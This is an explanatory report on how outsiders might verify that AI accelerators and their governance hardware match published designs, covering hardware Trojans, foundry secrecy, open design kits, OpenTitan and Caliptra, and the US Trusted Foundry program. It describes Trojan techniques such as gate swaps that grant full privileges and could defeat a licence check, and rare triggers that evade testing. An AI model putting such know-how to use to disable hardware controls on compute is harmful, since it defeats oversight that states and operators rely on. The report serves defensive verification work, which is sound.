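# Trusted foundries, split manufacturing and chip inspection: can outsiders confirm what is inside an AI accelerator?

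## What it means for a chip to match its published design

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres. Most companies that design these chips own no factory, so they send a drawing of the chip to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. Several proposals for regulating AI would add governance functions to these chips, meaning circuitry and firmware, on the accelerator or beside it, that report or restrict how its owner uses it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one version, a "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and can enforce rules on the chip's use. Under this proposal, the design would have to be fully open source before all parties could trust it.

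A published design describes what the maker meant to build. A verifier (a foreign state, an international body or a buyer that wants to rely on the chip) also has to know what the foundry built and what arrived. Defence agencies and chip companies have worried for well over a decade that these might differ from the design, and a verifier would have to borrow most of its methods from them.

Software users can quickly confirm that a downloaded program is the one experts reviewed by checking its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of symbols, and changing a single digit of the file changes the string drastically. The hardware designer Andrew Huang pointed out in his 2019 bunniestudios essay *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that chips have no equivalent check, and he concluded that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware. Even the complete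 manufacturing drawings of a modern processor would be of little use to an owner who has no practical way to compare them with the chip.

### From code to data centre

Engineers describe a chip's logic in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data move between storage elements and the operations applied to them on the way. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on chip supply chains from a blockchain research company, gives the one-line example of an output F that is the inverse of "(A and B) or (C and D)". Synthesis software translates such lines into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of single gates or storage elements, each reused many times across the chip. The library is part of the process design kit, the foundry's confidential rules and building blocks for one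 manufacturing process.

Other software then gives every cell a position and draws the wires. This produces a layout file, usually in GDSII format, that shows the chip layer by layer. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity agency, notes that designers also add circuitry at this stage that is not in the RTL. They add a network to distribute the clock signal, and scan chains through which a tester can reach the chip's internal state. An inspector therefore cannot assume that a gate is sabotage just because it is missing from the RTL.

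The foundry, or a mask house working for it, turns the layout into masks, the stencils used to print each layer on a silicon wafer with light. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to the equipment maker ASML, cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Engineers call the transistors and the lowest wiring the front end of line, and the wiring above them the back end. Workers then cut the wafer into chips, test them and seal each one in a package. In an AI accelerator, the package also holds memory chips. Someone loads keys and firmware, a server maker mounts the package on a board, and carriers take it to a data centre. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties with access to a chip between the foundry and the purchaser.

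Sisejkovic and colleagues listed who could tamper at each step of this chain. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues add people who intercept files on their way to the foundry, and Huang adds those who handle the finished goods.

| Step | Who could alter the chip | How |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | The designer's staff, sellers of ready-made circuit blocks, makers of design software | Write in extra logic, or supply a block that already contains it |
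| Netlist | The same people, an outside design house, the supplier of the cell library | Add or replace gates, or hide logic inside a standard cell |
| Layout file | The design house, foundry staff, anyone who intercepts the file | Swap one cell for another, or put new gates in empty space |
| Masks and wafer | The mask house, process engineers | Change a mask, or change the chemical doping that sets how a transistor behaves |
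| Package | The assembly plant | Add a component, such as an antenna |
| Server and delivery | Server makers, couriers, customs officers, warehouse staff | Exchange the device, or implant a part |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, holds that nobody can insert a Trojan into a chip after packaging. That is right about the circuit etched in the silicon, but a verifier cares about the whole device, so the last two rows count as well.

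### Three separate claims

"This accelerator matches its published design" bundles together three claims, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

The layout file that reached the foundry must implement the RTL code that the designer published. A dishonest designer could publish clean code and send a layout with an extra block in it. To rule this out, someone has to repeat the steps from code to layout, which requires the foundry's confidential design kit, or work backwards from the layout to the code. Baker and colleagues list that backward check, from a scanned chip to its design code, as an unsolved research problem.

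The foundry's masks and processing must also reproduce the layout file faithfully. Researchers at TalTech, the technical university in Tallinn, acted as a rogue foundry engineer and added four Trojans to the layout of an encryption circuit. They then ordered the chip and confirmed in the laboratory that all four leaked information. In one test, the chip leaked bits by varying its power consumption. The edit took little more than an hour with everyday design software, according to SoS-VO's *The Threat of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than We Have Thought*, although the team had first spent many months refining the method. The circuit measured 0.28 by 0.27 millimetres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the area of a large AI accelerator, so an attacker would have far more room to hide a Trojan on an accelerator.

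Comparing several chips with one another exposes a chip that differs from the others but, as Flashbots points out, not a Trojan that every chip carries. To find that, the inspector needs a reference, such as the layout file, that somebody can trace back to the RTL.

Last, the accelerator in the rack must have come from that production run, and nobody can have altered it on the way. The difficulty Huang described is greatest here. The detailed inspection methods he knew of in 2019 either destroyed the chip under an electron microscope or needed an X-ray instrument the size of a building. A verifier who destroys one chip still has to argue that the others are like it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes supporting that argument with cameras and foreign observers in the factories, tamper-evident packaging between sites,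 and random assignment of finished devices to customers so that nobody can steer a bad batch to a chosen buyer.

A chip can pass on all three counts and still be unsafe to rely on. The published design may contain a weakness that no reviewer recognised. A governance function that signs its reports also needs a secret key. Flashbots notes that if a factory generates the key outside the chip and then loads it, whoever generated it can keep a copy and forge reports later. Inspecting the chip under a microscope would not reveal the copy, because it leaves no mark on the silicon.

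### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry during design or manufacture. Engineers describe one by its trigger (the condition that switches it on) and its payload (the effect it has).

A processor can use a handful of gates to decide whether a program may read protected memory. The gates combine a few bits about the program's status into one signal, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Dorschel and colleagues tampered with this decision in the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, by swapping gates without moving any wires. In a version for a 65-nanometre process, they made three swaps between XOR and XNOR gates, which give opposite outputs for the same inputs. In a 28-nanometre version, two swaps between inverters, which flip a signal, and buffers, which pass it on unchanged, were enough. The signal was then always 1, so every program ran with the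 highest privileges. The team worked only in layout files and did not manufacture either chip. A governance function that checks for a valid licence before letting a workload run would presumably also end in a yes-or-no signal, and a similar swap could defeat it.

This Trojan has no trigger and is always on. Dorschel and colleagues concede that it would be discovered as soon as a program tried to access something forbidden and succeeded. A stealthier version would need a trigger and many more altered cells. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) gives a small example in code. The trigger fires when a byte of data is a palindrome, with four bits mirroring the other four. The Trojan then stops a counter from resetting, which corrupts one transaction after another. One random byte in sixteen is a palindrome, so this trigger would soon fire by chance. A serious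 attacker would choose a much rarer value, a long sequence of events, or a counter that takes months to fill.

### Why factory tests can miss them

Manufacturers test their chips for defects such as a broken wire or a transistor that never switches. Engineers compute the test patterns from the netlist they intended, so no patterns are designed to exercise gates that somebody added. If the added gates have a rare trigger, they also do nothing during the test, and *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) warns that simulation, random testing and production patterns may all fail to set them off. For example, if the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, there are 2^64 possibilities, about 18 billion billion. A tester that tried a billion random values every second would need almost 600 years, on average, to hit it.

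An always-on Trojan is easier to detect. Dorschel and colleagues presume that many functional tests would have difficulty detecting the changes to their processor, but they ran no such tests. There is reason to doubt their presumption, because a swapped gate with inverted output gives the wrong answer on every input, and a scan test computed from the unaltered netlist should catch that sort of fault.

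All of this depends on honest people writing the test patterns and running the tester. Rekhi and colleagues classify testing as security-critical because a compromised test house would let infected chips reach the market. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body or several states do the testing instead of the manufacturer, with chips assigned to test sites at random.

### Whom the verifier distrusts

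Most research on Trojans assumes an honest designer who distrusts the foundry. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design has no backdoors when it leaves the design house. Sisejkovic and colleagues treat the design's owner as trusted and explicitly exclude clients who doubt the owner. In this trusted-designer model, the inspector works for the designer, or with its help, and has the true layout file. Researchers rarely consider whether the design sent to the foundry was the published one, because the person asking is the one who sent it.

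A foreign state or buyer may also distrust the designer and the government that can pressure the designer. China's internet regulator voiced this suspicion about Nvidia's H20 accelerator in 2025. Baker and colleagues write that in this untrusted-designer model, the verifier must check that the hardware matches its claimed design and that the design has no backdoors. The verifier can't simply trust the design it inspects against, because the design comes from a party it suspects. Publishing the design does not fully solve this problem. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers, and they expect sufficiently suspicious states to insist on jointly designing the governance hardware from scratch.

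The scores that Sisejkovic and colleagues gave to each opening for attack show how much depends on the choice to trust the designer. They define the effort of inserting a Trojan as κ/τ and its impact as τ × δ. κ stands for the reverse engineering an attacker must do and runs from 1 for RTL to 5 for a finished device. τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one. δ is 2 for someone with direct access to the design and 1 otherwise. A rogue employee editing RTL at the trusted designer scores 1 for effort and 2 for impact. An outside design house doing the same scores 0.5 and 4, the worst combination in the study. A wary foreign state would also set τ to 2 for the designer, whose scores would then be 0.5 and 4 as well. The scores are defined rankings, not measurements, but they show that the literature's reassuring view of the designer is an assumption.

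Rekhi and colleagues count the designer among the possible attackers and rate it as more dangerous than the manufacturer. A conspiracy of everyone in the chain scores 10 on their ten-point scale, but the score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to add hardware that inspectors might notice. Their point about designers still seems right, but their point about manufacturers looks weaker because Dorschel and colleagues got their effect by exchanging existing cells.

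Parties to an agreement may also have different fears. A state that buys accelerators may worry that a hidden switch lets the seller's government disable or spy on them, while a state that relies on the chips' governance functions may worry that someone has secretly disabled those functions. The number of chips an attacker must compromise also depends on the goal. According to Aarne and Petrie, evading limits on AI development would take many, whereas smuggling a powerful model out of the controlled system might take just one.

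### Cases in real products

There is little public evidence of hardware Trojans in commercial chips, and Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that no real-world case had been confirmed. They mention speculation that a Trojan caused a Syrian radar system to miss an air strike. They also doubt that a company would disclose finding an infected chip, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred.

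The best-known candidate for a hardware backdoor dates from 2012, when Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported the "first real-world detection of a backdoor" in a microchip, made by the Californian company Microsemi. It allowed them to reprogram supposedly secure memory. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* reported that the company could neither confirm nor deny the finding. The backdoor's origin was less clear than its existence. Scientific American's *Researchers Discover Hacker-Ready Computer Chips* stressed that nobody had evidence of who put it there, and that an engineer might have left it in for testing. An inspector who finds an undocumented circuit in an AI accelerator would face the same uncertainty about who put it there and why.

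There is somewhat better evidence that finished equipment has been tampered with. The computer scientist Abhi Shelat told Communications of the ACM that there is evidence of sophisticated organisations intercepting hardware ordered by a victim and implanting Trojan components in it. Bloomberg's allegation of spy chips on server motherboards is shakier, and Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia notes that it met with scepticism. In October, Antipov reported spy chips in Trezor wallets, which store cryptocurrency keys, and wrote that the maker had denied the problem although it had received evidence two months earlier (*В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы*, "Spy chips found in Trezor wallets too", October 2026).

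## Design documents: what publication gives an inspector

Under a microscope, a chip is a stack of shapes: metal strips, plugs that connect the layers and, at the bottom, transistors. Software generates these shapes from RTL code, and the same code can produce many different layouts depending on the manufacturing process and the settings. An inspector who has only the RTL therefore can't tell whether a particular metal strip belongs there. The layout file would show whether it does, but it is almost never public for an advanced chip.

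A chip's layout gives away much of the foundry's process design kit. *Democratizing Silicon*, a talk on open chip design by Benini, Gürkaynak and Wallentowitz (2026), lists what a kit contains: rules for the width and spacing of wires, the thickness of each layer, and electrical models of the transistors. Foundries regard this information as the core of their business. According to Flashbots, foundries' confidentiality agreements also cover layout files, so a designer cannot publish a layout even if every circuit in it is the designer's own. One slide in the talk compares the same kind of logic gate in two processes. It gives the size of the gate from an open 130-nanometre kit as 5.76 by 4.22 micrometres, but that of the 22-nanometre gate as "YY" by "ZZ", presumably because the real figures are confidential.

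Sharing a design is slow even when everybody is willing. Benini's group designed a clock generator in 2016, and other researchers keep asking for a copy. To share it, the group needs permission from the foundry, the owner of the standard cells and the maker of the design software. Benini and colleagues say this takes six months on average, and that they have to repeat the process for each new recipient. An inspector from a rival state would probably wait at least as long.

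### The checks between code and layout

Chip companies already check that their layout implements their RTL, because a mistake would ruin an expensive production run. An inspector who had the files could repeat those checks.

Equivalence checking compares the RTL with the netlist. The software pairs each storage element in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, then looks for any input that would make the two store different values. For example, the output F from the previous section is the inverse of "(A and B) or (C and D)". Suppose the netlist builds F from two NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, and feeds their results into an AND gate. The checker connects the two versions of F to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if they differ. A solver then searches for values of A, B, C and D that make the XOR gate output 1. None of the 16 combinations does, so the netlist's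 version of F matches the RTL. If somebody had replaced the AND gate with a NAND gate, all 16 combinations would make the XOR gate output 1.

For larger circuits, the solver analyzes the formulas instead of trying the combinations one at a time. A Trojan triggered by a single 64-bit value could go undetected through centuries of random testing, but the trigger's rarity alone would not keep a solver from finding it. Solvers have more difficulty with large circuits and with arithmetic, including the large multipliers that fill AI accelerators, so engineers split the problem into pieces and give the checker hints about how the synthesis software built each one.

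The method has two gaps that a saboteur could use. The checker reads each standard cell's function from a text description in the library, so it will pass a cell whose layout implements a different one. Engineers usually run the check with the scan chains switched off, so logic that works only in test mode needs a separate check.

Layout-versus-schematic comparison, or LVS, checks the step from netlist to layout. The software identifies a transistor wherever gate material crosses active silicon in the layout, traces the wires between transistors, and rebuilds a netlist from these shapes. It then compares the result with the netlist the designer intended. The gate swaps that Dorschel and colleagues made in the Ibex processor should fail this comparison if the inspector runs it on the file actually used to make the masks and has a trustworthy netlist to compare it with.

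LVS depends on a rule file, called a deck, that defines which combinations of shapes form which devices in a given process. Whether outsiders can run LVS depends largely on whether they are allowed to have the deck. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) compares free and commercial design software for physics experiments. With the open 130-nanometre kit from the German institute IHP, free programs handled every step from synthesis to LVS. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a chip for a non-silicon process whose owner had not released open decks. The chip's designers drew the layout with free software but needed commercial tools for the final checks.

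| Check | Leading-edge process | Process with an open kit |
|---|---|---|
| Read and simulate the RTL | Anyone, for the parts the maker published | Anyone |
| RTL against netlist | Needs the confidential cell library, and in practice a licensed checker | Anyone, though free checkers are less capable |
| Netlist against layout | Needs the layout, the foundry's deck and licensed software | Anyone, if the designer publishes the layout |
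| Layout against silicon | Needs the confidential layout and a laboratory | Needs a laboratory |

Licences for commercial design software are a smaller obstacle than access to the foundry's files. Flashbots puts the price of the software at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year, which a state could easily pay, but money won't get the files from a foundry that refuses to release them.

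### What OpenTitan and Caliptra publish

OpenTitan is probably the best example so far of a commercial security chip with a public design. It is a root of trust, a small chip that checks a device's firmware at start-up and holds the keys for signing reports, so it does much of what a governance function would need to do. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks now contain OpenTitan chips made by the Taiwanese firm Nuvoton, and that Google expected to put them in its data centres later in the year. The post calls the chips "transparent and independently verifiable".

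That is fair for the logic. Anyone may read, simulate and reuse the RTL, and OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* points to a public dashboard with the results of more than 40,000 tests a night. But *OpenTitan*, a page from lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the project, says that anyone building the chip also needs analog circuits, memories, power circuits and some software that belong to foundries and chip vendors and are typically closed.

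Some of the closed parts are important for security. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* covers a block that contains the clocks, the voltage regulators, the random number generator and the sensors that detect physical attack. The specification describes each signal that connects the block to the rest of the chip, but not how the block's circuits work. An outsider therefore can't review the source of the chip's random numbers, and a generator with a hidden bias could make secret keys guessable. The memory that permanently stores settings and secrets is also closed. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* describes a public stand-in that lets people simulate the design without the proprietary memory, but the stand-in is not the circuit on the chip.

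In 2025, Google promised "a fully transparent design and origin" in *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon*. That claims too much, given the closed blocks and the unpublished layout. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has independently tested engineering and production chips, working with the design teams, and its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures. But the institute was looking for ways to attack the chip, which is different from checking that the silicon matches the code. An inspector who wanted to check that would have trouble getting samples, since lowRISC says the chips are not sold on the open market. Buying Chromebooks and removing the chips might be the simplest way.

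Caliptra, a root of trust that companies build into a larger chip, is closer to AI hardware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the industry group that hosts the project, names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as founders and includes GPUs among the chips Caliptra is intended for. The project publishes the specification, RTL and firmware, and chipmakers are supposed to use the code unmodified, so a reader could know exactly what logic to expect. However, the CHIPS Alliance specification explicitly excludes how companies turn the code into silicon. Companies following the project's integration guides supply their own process-specific modules and replace the default wiring between blocks with a proprietary version.

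So the public design covers the Caliptra block but not the wires that feed it or the circuitry beyond them. In one configuration, the host chip measures its own firmware and sends the result to Caliptra, which stores and signs it. If the host chip sent a false measurement, even a flawless Caliptra block would put a valid signature on it.

### Which processes have open kits

Flashbots gave 130 nanometres as the most advanced process with an open kit, but that figure is slightly out of date. *How Public Investment Has Grown Open Silicon*, from NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open technology, describes how the American foundry SkyWater released the first open kit, for 130 nanometres, and how GlobalFoundries followed with one for 180 nanometres. IHP added its own for 130 nanometres. In October 2025 the Chinese foundry ICsprout released a kit for 55 nanometres.

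The 55-nanometre kit isn't ready for this purpose. ICsprout offers it as a preview that has not passed full silicon testing, and forbids its use for commercial mass production. *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025), the announcement by its co-developers, ECOS Team, says that the first release left out the GDS files of the standard cells. It included the cells' outlines and connection points, which are enough for software to place and wire them. The missing files hold the shapes inside the cells, which an inspector would look for under a microscope. In April 2026, Benini and colleagues still judged practical designs "a bit far away". *Recommendations for open-source PDKs and EDA tooling*, from the European chip design platform EuroCDP, also puts the limit for manufacturable open kits at 130 nanometres.

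AI accelerators are far outside this range. Scheffler, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI*, list Nvidia's B200 as made in TSMC's 4-nanometre-class process. Their own Occamy, a research chip with 432 processor cores, shows how far open design can currently go. Its core logic is public, but the team built the chip in a confidential 12-nanometre process with commercial software, standard cells from Arm and memory interfaces from Rambus. They argue that a design open from end to end would let third parties verify every step without trusting anyone, but that designers can't achieve this at 12 nanometres and below because only the foundries can release the process design kits.

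Flashbots thought it realistic that some kits around 28 nanometres would open within two years, since those processes are old enough that a foundry would lose little by opening them. Benini and colleagues' 2026 list included none. The group has gathered more than 300 signatures on an open letter asking for kits between 65 and 28 nanometres. Those kits would help with small governance chips but would not make the layout of an accelerator public.

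### Ways round the secrecy

The most practical way to check a leading-edge chip today is to let selected inspectors see the confidential files. In Flashbots' description, they would certify that the layout follows from the public netlist and the design kit, and that images of the chip match the layout. If every member of a committee has to sign, one honest member can block a false certificate. The weakness is that the foundry chooses the members. The members would also be relying on the foundry's own deck and cell library, so they should check the transistors in each type of cell against its stated function. This is manageable because a library has far fewer types of cell than a chip has gates.

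Flashbots also suggests replacing the committee's assurance with a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation gave a certain result, which can keep the inputs secret. Anyone could then confirm that a hidden layout matched a public netlist. Each proof would take a lot of computation, but only a few would be needed, since inspectors could compare later chips with the images already certified. A foundry that hides its layouts may well object to certified photographs of them circulating, and Flashbots warns that the foundry might deny uncooperative designers access to its best processes.

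A maker could instead disclose the layout of the governance block alone. This protects the rest of the accelerator's design but protects the foundry less, because the block uses the same standard cells as everything around it. Benini and colleagues mention that a designer could in theory send a layout that gives only the name and position of each cell. An inspector might still use such a file to check that all the places labelled as the same cell look alike in the images. The larger difficulty, which Caliptra illustrates, is that a circuit outside the block can feed it false data or ignore its commands even if the block itself is perfect. The disclosure would therefore have to include every wire that enters or leaves the block, and the logic at the other end.

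Moving the governance function to a separate chip, made in an older open process, avoids the foundry's secrecy for that function, though the accelerator itself stays as closed as before. Benini's group made one such chip, Basilisk, with IHP's open kit. It has a single 64-bit core that runs Linux, covers 34 square millimetres and runs at 62 megahertz, which is slow but probably fast enough to check a licence or sign a report. It couldn't watch what the accelerator is computing, because its link to other chips carries 77 megabytes a second, while the B200 exchanges 8 terabytes a second with its memory, about 100,000 times as much. Flashbots points out that the larger features of older processes make a Trojan easier to find, but also make it easier for an attacker to probe the chip.

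A verifier that trusts neither the designer nor the foundry would ideally not need the layout file. It would photograph every layer, use software to recognise the cells and trace the wires, and run an equivalence check between the recovered netlist and the public RTL. Baker and colleagues listed this backward route as unsolved. Equivalence checkers normally pair storage elements by name, and shapes on silicon have no names. Software that identified 99.9999% of a billion gates correctly would also misread a thousand of them, and someone would have to recheck each one to rule out sabotage. A published netlist would make the task easier, since the software could match one network of gates against another.

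A cheaper but much weaker option, proposed by Huang, is to work out from the public code how much logic each region of the chip should contain, then look for regions that hold too much. The argument is that a foundry able to pack gates more tightly would earn more by advertising this than by saving the space for a Trojan. Flashbots notes that nobody has yet developed the proofs needed to set such limits. Even with those proofs, the method would miss a swap of one gate for another, because the swap adds no logic.

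### Flaws in the published design

All of these checks treat the published design as correct. If the design contains a deliberate weakness, synthesis will carry it into the netlist, equivalence checking will report a match, and the inspector will find that the silicon matches the layout.

Testing leaves fewer places to hide a payload but doesn't eliminate them. OpenTitan's tests reach more than 90% on the project's coverage measures, which record how much of the code and how many of the planned situations the tests have exercised. A payload with a rare trigger could sit in the remainder, so a suspicious reader might well start there. Formal tools can do more, but only for specific properties that someone has thought to check. Flashbots cites programs that work from the RTL or netlist to verify certain defences against side channels, meaning leaks through power use or timing.

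Aarne and Petrie give two suspected precedents from cryptography, the Dual_EC_DRBG standard mentioned earlier and the older encryption standard DES. DES is a weaker example than they suggest, because the unexplained tables at its core, which people suspected for years, turned out to strengthen it against an attack that was not yet public. Its real weakness was a short key, which everyone could see. Outsiders could not tell whether the tables were a trick or a precaution because nobody had given them the reasons for the design. This supports their proposal that, where states do not insist on a joint design, designers justify every choice to reviewers from the states concerned. Aarne and Petrie expect such reviews to work better for logic than for tamper-proof enclosures, where the science is less settled.

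States that cannot work together could use two governance processors, each designed and made by one bloc to the same specification. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one chip would be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie reject a simpler exchange in which each bloc builds the processors that govern the other's chips, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism would let the builder restrict its rival's computers.

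## Accreditation records: the US Trusted Foundry program

The US Department of Defense buys custom chips for weapons, satellites and encryption equipment from commercial factories. Since 2003 it has tried to secure these chips by vetting the companies that handle them. One of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), examines a supplier's staff, premises and procedures, and accredits the suppliers that pass. A verifier might hope to use DMEA's records as evidence about an AI accelerator, since its assessors have been inside the factory and nobody has to take a chip apart.

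The program goes by two names, which refer to different things. The Trusted Foundry is the plant (now plants) under a long-term government contract, which IBM once held and GlobalFoundries holds today. Trusted Suppliers are all the companies with DMEA accreditation, many of which do not handle wafers.

### What DMEA examines

A company can apply for accreditation in one or more services, and DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists services from design to testing. In September 2023, 83 suppliers, including 16 foundries, held accreditation for 193 services in nine areas. These figures come from *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), the National Defense Industrial Association's slides for a panel of accredited suppliers at one of its conferences.

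The table lists the nine areas. Its last column shows how *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) rated the risk that someone alters the product at each stage. Congress ordered the review, and Victoria Coleman, who was the US Air Force's chief scientist, led its panel of 27 experts.

| Service | What the supplier does | Risk of alteration |
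|---|---|---|
| Design | Turns a specification into a layout file | High |
| Mask data parsing | Prepares the layout for the mask maker | No separate rating |
| Mask manufacturing | Makes the masks | Medium-low |
| Aggregation | Combines several customers' designs on one wafer | No separate rating |
| Foundry | Makes the wafers | Medium-low |
| Post-processing | Does further work on finished wafers | No separate rating |
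| Packaging and assembly | Seals the chips in packages | High |
| Test | Tests wafers or packaged chips | High |
| Broker | Arranges the work among accredited suppliers | No separate rating |

According to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), accreditation covers cleared premises and staff, quality management, control of design versions, a custody plan, internal and external audits, and controls on the manufacturing process. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year. Another agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, grants the clearances. US rules reserve facility clearances for companies organised and located in the United States, and a company with a foreign parent must accept an arrangement that limits the parent's influence over classified work.

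A verifier would probably want the custody plan most. NDIA describes documents that track materials and parts from acquisition through transfer and handling to disposal, logs of materials and staff, and "line-of-sight monitoring", meaning somebody keeps the parts in view. Disposal matters because a rejected wafer carries the same circuits as a good one, and anyone who took it from the scrap could study the design.

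Company announcements often mention "Category 1A", which Defense and Munitions, reporting on GlobalFoundries' plants, calls the highest security level. The label applies to a particular service at a particular site, not to the whole company. For instance, Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems Trusted Supplier accreditation* (2017) reported that Mercury, which makes military computing equipment, held it for design in Massachusetts and for brokering, packaging, assembly and testing in Arizona.

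An accredited plant can also make chips outside its accredited process. GlobalFoundries offers government customers an ordinary commercial flow, a flow that meets export-control rules and a Trusted flow. Chesebrough (2022), in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, tells buyers to request the Trusted flow explicitly at every stage. So an AI accelerator could be made in an accredited plant without any of the Trusted flow's extra protection.

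### When the Pentagon must use an accredited supplier

The main rule is Department of Defense Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks*. The current version (2024) applies to national security systems and to others that are critical to military or intelligence missions. If a chip for such a system is custom designed and custom manufactured, or tailored to a specific military use, the buying office must get it from an accredited supplier that uses an accredited process. If no such supplier is available, the head of the relevant military department or agency can approve another source after considering the risks.

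An AI accelerator from a manufacturer's catalogue is neither custom nor tailored, so the Pentagon could fill a data centre with them without involving an accredited supplier. Coleman found that the vast majority of the department's chip purchases do not go through the trusted supply chain. The rule also binds only the department's own offices, as NDIA points out, so it doesn't bind a contractor unless the contract includes it.

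The rule has caused trouble when accredited plants lacked the technology a project needed. A program for new military GPS receivers found no accredited supplier with a suitable process, and officials refused its requests for an exemption. Its staff then wrote an analysis of the risks and the protections they could apply instead, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved it. According to Coleman, the program took more than two years to gain access to the technology.

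### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the program in 2003, according to NDIA. The NSA's Trusted Access Program Office managed a ten-year contract with IBM, which started work in 2004. According to Futurum Group's *DoD Partners with GLOBALFOUNDRIES to Manufacture Secure Chips*, the plant in Burlington, Vermont, which IBM then owned, was the first to gain trusted status, in 2005.

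IBM was the only US-based company that could meet the agencies' need for trusted advanced chips, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak 2015), testimony from a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2006 the Pentagon opened the program to firms with older technology. By August 2014 it had 63 trusted suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could make chips. Industry officials told GAO that buyers made little use of these suppliers because the suppliers lacked IBM's manufacturing processes. GAO generally counted anything of 90 nanometres or smaller as "leading-edge", which was not an especially strict standard.

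In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business. Coleman cites this payment as a sign of how unforgiving the economics of chip making are. The transfer went through in July 2015. Mak told Congress that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative to IBM's former plants and that its future access to their technology was uncertain. She noted that the Defense Science Board, an advisory committee, had urged action ten years earlier, and that the department had kept relying on a single source.

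The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) describes how the program continued after the sale. A federal committee reviewed the takeover, and GlobalFoundries formed a US subsidiary that signed a Special Security Agreement. Such agreements put cleared US citizens on the subsidiary's board and restrict the parent's access to classified work. The government then transferred IBM's contract to the subsidiary. The institute thought the Pentagon was still at "very high risk" of losing access, since either side could leave the contract each year. GlobalFoundries had never been profitable, and the contract brought in less than 2% of its revenue. The institute recommended split manufacturing, in which a commercial plant would make the transistors and a government plant would add the wiring.

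GlobalFoundries stayed, but in August 2018 it stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, and the accredited suppliers fell further behind the leading edge. On 31 March 2023, DMEA accredited the company's 12-nanometre process at its plant in Malta, New York. Semiconductor Digest quoted DMEA's director calling it the most advanced process for custom chips from any accredited supplier. By then, TSMC was making chips with its 3-nanometre process.

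In September 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a third ten-year contract. Defense and Munitions reported an initial award of $17.3 million and a ceiling of about $3.1 billion. The government doesn't have to spend up to the ceiling, and even if it did, the contract would average about $310 million a year, far too little to build and run a leading-edge plant.

### Zero trust and measured assurance

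Around 2020, Pentagon officials began to call for "zero trust" in chips. The phrase comes from network security, where it means a computer gets no privileges just for being on the internal network and must authenticate every request. Applied to chips, it means treating every part as suspect, even one from an accredited American plant, until tests and records justify using it.

The department's version was called quantifiable assurance. Chip designers and factories already record huge amounts of data for quality control, and government analysts would search these data for signs of tampering. Coleman writes that an unexplained delay might mean somebody had time to interfere with a batch of wafers, a batch processed at different settings from the others would raise questions, and production counts could reveal extra copies. The panel said the newer method relies on trusting data, while the Trusted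 Foundry relies on trusting people. It disliked the name because it thought assurance can't be measured, only argued for from evidence.

A congressional committee wrote in 2022 that measured assurance was more viable in the long run, because it would let the Pentagon use high-volume commercial plants without classified facilities or staff with security clearances. Pentagon officials had said they could not plan a transition until someone had proved that the new method protected chips at least as well as the old one. The committee feared that this standard was impossible to meet, because it is hard to prove that any security model works. The complaint seems fair, because nobody had asked the Trusted Foundry program for such a proof.

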